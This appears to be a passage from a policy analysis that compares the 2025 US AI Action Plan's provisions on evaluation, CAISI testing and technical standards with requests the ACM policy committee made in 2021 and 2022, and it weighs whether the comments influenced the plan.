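The consultation closed on May 29, and in July the White House still described the new strategy as "forthcoming". It listed research into new approaches that could make AI more capable as one priority for the strategy and interpretability, control and robustness as the other, but it did not list ethics.

### Evaluation

The Action Plan has a section on evaluation, with fairly concrete proposals. NIST would publish guidelines to help federal agencies test the AI they use, and CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. The Energy Department and NSF would pay for testbeds, where researchers try out systems in secure, realistic settings such as farms and hospitals. Officials also want NIST and the science agencies to improve the science of measurement.

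The Action Plan leaves open whether AI systems outside government have to be tested. It recommends that "over time" regulators "should explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI. An agency could follow that recommendation by discussing evaluations without requiring any.

CAISI has the main role for frontier models. The Commerce Department renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and gave it a narrower mission focused on voluntary agreements with developers and demonstrable security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The plan fits that mission closely. CAISI would test American frontier models in partnership with their developers, look for back doors in foreign models, and check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. AAAI had wanted the institute's staff to grow by 10 percent a year. The White House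 asked agencies to recruit leading AI researchers but gave no number, and IAPP points out that NIST had been losing staff and money.

Some of this work followed quickly. On July 29, six days after the plan came out, NIST released an outline for guidance on testing and evaluating AI and asked for comments, according to the law firm Akin (2025). In September CAISI published almost exactly the kind of test the plan had described two months earlier, an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that they trailed American models in performance and security and were four times as likely to repeat false or misleading Chinese government narratives.

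Congress has been slower. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which had not become law by early December 2026. It would set up a programme in the Energy Department to test the most advanced AI systems, and developers could not release such a system without taking part. Anyone who broke the rules would face civil penalties for each day of the violation. That would be much stronger than the Action Plan's voluntary testing. But because the bill is aimed at frontier AI, it would probably not cover a simple program that ranks job applicants. The committee had wanted to close that gap by ranking systems according to their impact.

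### Technical standards

The domestic work on standards is spread across the plan. NIST would bring companies, academics and others together to develop national standards in areas such as health care, energy and agriculture, and to measure how much AI raises productivity there. It would also help write security standards for data centres that handle military and intelligence work. A separate group of officials would recommend minimum quality standards for scientific data used to train models. The White House asked NIST only to "consider" turning its programme for evaluating deepfake detectors into a formal guideline.

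Under the Action Plan, the State and Commerce Departments would use American influence in international standards bodies to promote approaches that favour innovation and to counter China. The plan accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The White House also wants to export standards to allies, along with chips and models. Standards are therefore partly a trade policy in the plan, while the committee and its members saw them mainly as a way to make systems safer and easier to inspect. The two aims can coincide, since buyers in other countries may prefer products that meet a well-tested specification.

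Nearly all of this is voluntary for private companies. A notable exception is biology, where any institution that takes federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Three years earlier, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had similarly argued that organisations would not control the risks that automated decisions posed to others if doing so was optional. The administration evidently accepts this reasoning where a failure could release a pathogen, but did not extend it to lending or hiring.

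### The committee's earlier requests, one by one

The table compares USTPC's positions from 2021 and 2022 with the plan. "Matched" means officials recommended much the same action, and "partly matched" means their recommendation is narrower or weaker. "Contradicted" means officials pushed agencies in the opposite direction. The research requests and the tiers come from ACM's *Comments in Response to RFI to the Update* (2022), and the remaining principles come mostly from the 2017 statement.

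| The committee's request | What decides it in the plan | Class |
|---|---|---|
| More research on safety and security | "Prioritize fundamental advancements in AI interpretability, control, and robustness" | Matched |
| More research on ethical, legal and societal implications | A research hub on AI and jobs, but nothing on ethics | Partly matched |
| Records of where training data came from | Federally funded researchers to disclose "non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets" | Partly matched |
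| Routine testing, including for discrimination | Support for "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", without mention of discrimination | Partly matched |
| Independent verification of high-impact systems | CAISI to test frontier models "in partnership with frontier AI developers" | Partly matched |
| Stricter duties for systems with more impact | No tiers | Absent |
| A broad definition of AI | No definition in the three pillars | Absent |
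| Ways to challenge a decision and obtain redress | No such measure | Absent |
| Institutions responsible for their algorithms' decisions | Review of cases with "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation" | Possibly contradicted |

These labels involve a lot of judgment, as the case of independent verification shows. Under the committee's 2022 proposal, a program that a county court uses to score defendants for bail would rank high and would need an audit trail and an outside check.

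Three provisions of the plan come near this case. CAISI's testing of frontier models involves an outside examiner, but it checks whether the models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, which does not apply to a bail score. NIST's guidelines would help a federal agency test a product it had bought, and that would count as independent of the developer, but a county court is not a federal agency. The плan also suggests that regulators explore evaluations, which does not oblige anyone to test anything. The plan therefore supports independent testing but would still leave the bail program unchecked. "Partly matched" seems fair for the request as a whole, though a reader who cared only about courts, employers and lenders could reasonably say the plan omits it.

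The administration's closest equivalent to the committee's tiers is in a separate memorandum that OMB issued in April 2025, one of two revised memoranda Trump had ordered in January. It keeps a category of "high-impact" AI for uses with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely effects and, where appropriate, let people appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. These requirements cover three of the things the committee wanted, but only for the federal government's own use of AI.

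The table's last row is the most doubtful. The White House told the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to review investigations begun under Biden and to seek changes to past orders that burden AI innovation too much. In December 2025 the commission cited the plan when it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. That case concerned what customers might do with a product, whereas the committee wanted institutions to answer for their own decisions. If the commission drops only cases like Rytr's, the plan hardly affects the committee's principle, but dropping cases against companies that use faulty software on the public would contradict it.

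### Why a match is weak evidence of influence

The Action Plan matches USTPC's requests most clearly on safety research, but many others asked for the same things. For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Washington think tank IFP used AI to extract 4,784 separate recommendations from the 721 submissions from organisations that it judged most likely to contain real policy ideas. It found 462 on basic science, where common requests included more federal money for AI research and access to computing through NAIRR. It also found 605 on gathering evidence of AI's risks, including requests for interpretability funding and a stronger AI Safety Institute. The counts are approximate, and one recommendation can fall under several topics, but they are large enough that the White House would have received each of these ideas many times even without USTPC's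 submission.

The administration would already have known most of the committee's proposals. NSF had been running the NAIRR pilot for a year when the consultation opened. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force recommended wider access to research computing and work on AI evaluation, according to the House Science Committee's hearing charter. The 2019 research strategy already included safety and security.

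IAPP compared the plan with about 755 submissions from organisations and academics. It sorted the plan's actions into those that followed significant trends in the comments and those that seemed to come from the administration itself. It put AI education, energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and industry in the first group. It put export controls, chip manufacturing and "woke AI" in the second, because the White House gave them much more weight than the commenters had. IAPP also listed three popular requests that the plan left out: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses.

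That third omission covers the committee's impact tiers, which were a version of the risk-based rules that, according to IAPP, many organisations wanted in 2025. Such rules conflicted with the plan's aim of reducing burdens on companies, and the White House left them out despite that support.

IAPP's analysis does not explain how its two analysts coded the comments or how many organisations supported each idea, so readers cannot check phrases like "countless calls" and "a significant number". Another reader might have classified major and minor trends differently. Even with perfect counts, the method could show only that the plan agreed with many commenters, not whether officials took ideas from the comments or already held them before the consultation.

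The advocacy group Public Knowledge disliked most of the plan, but Nicholas Garcia said in its statement, *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, that some of the experts' messages had clearly reached the White House. Garcia gave the sections on evaluation and interpretability research as examples. Garcia may well be right about experts as a group, but crediting any one of them would require more specific evidence, such as an unusual proposal that appears in a single filing and then in the plan, or an official's account of where an idea came from.
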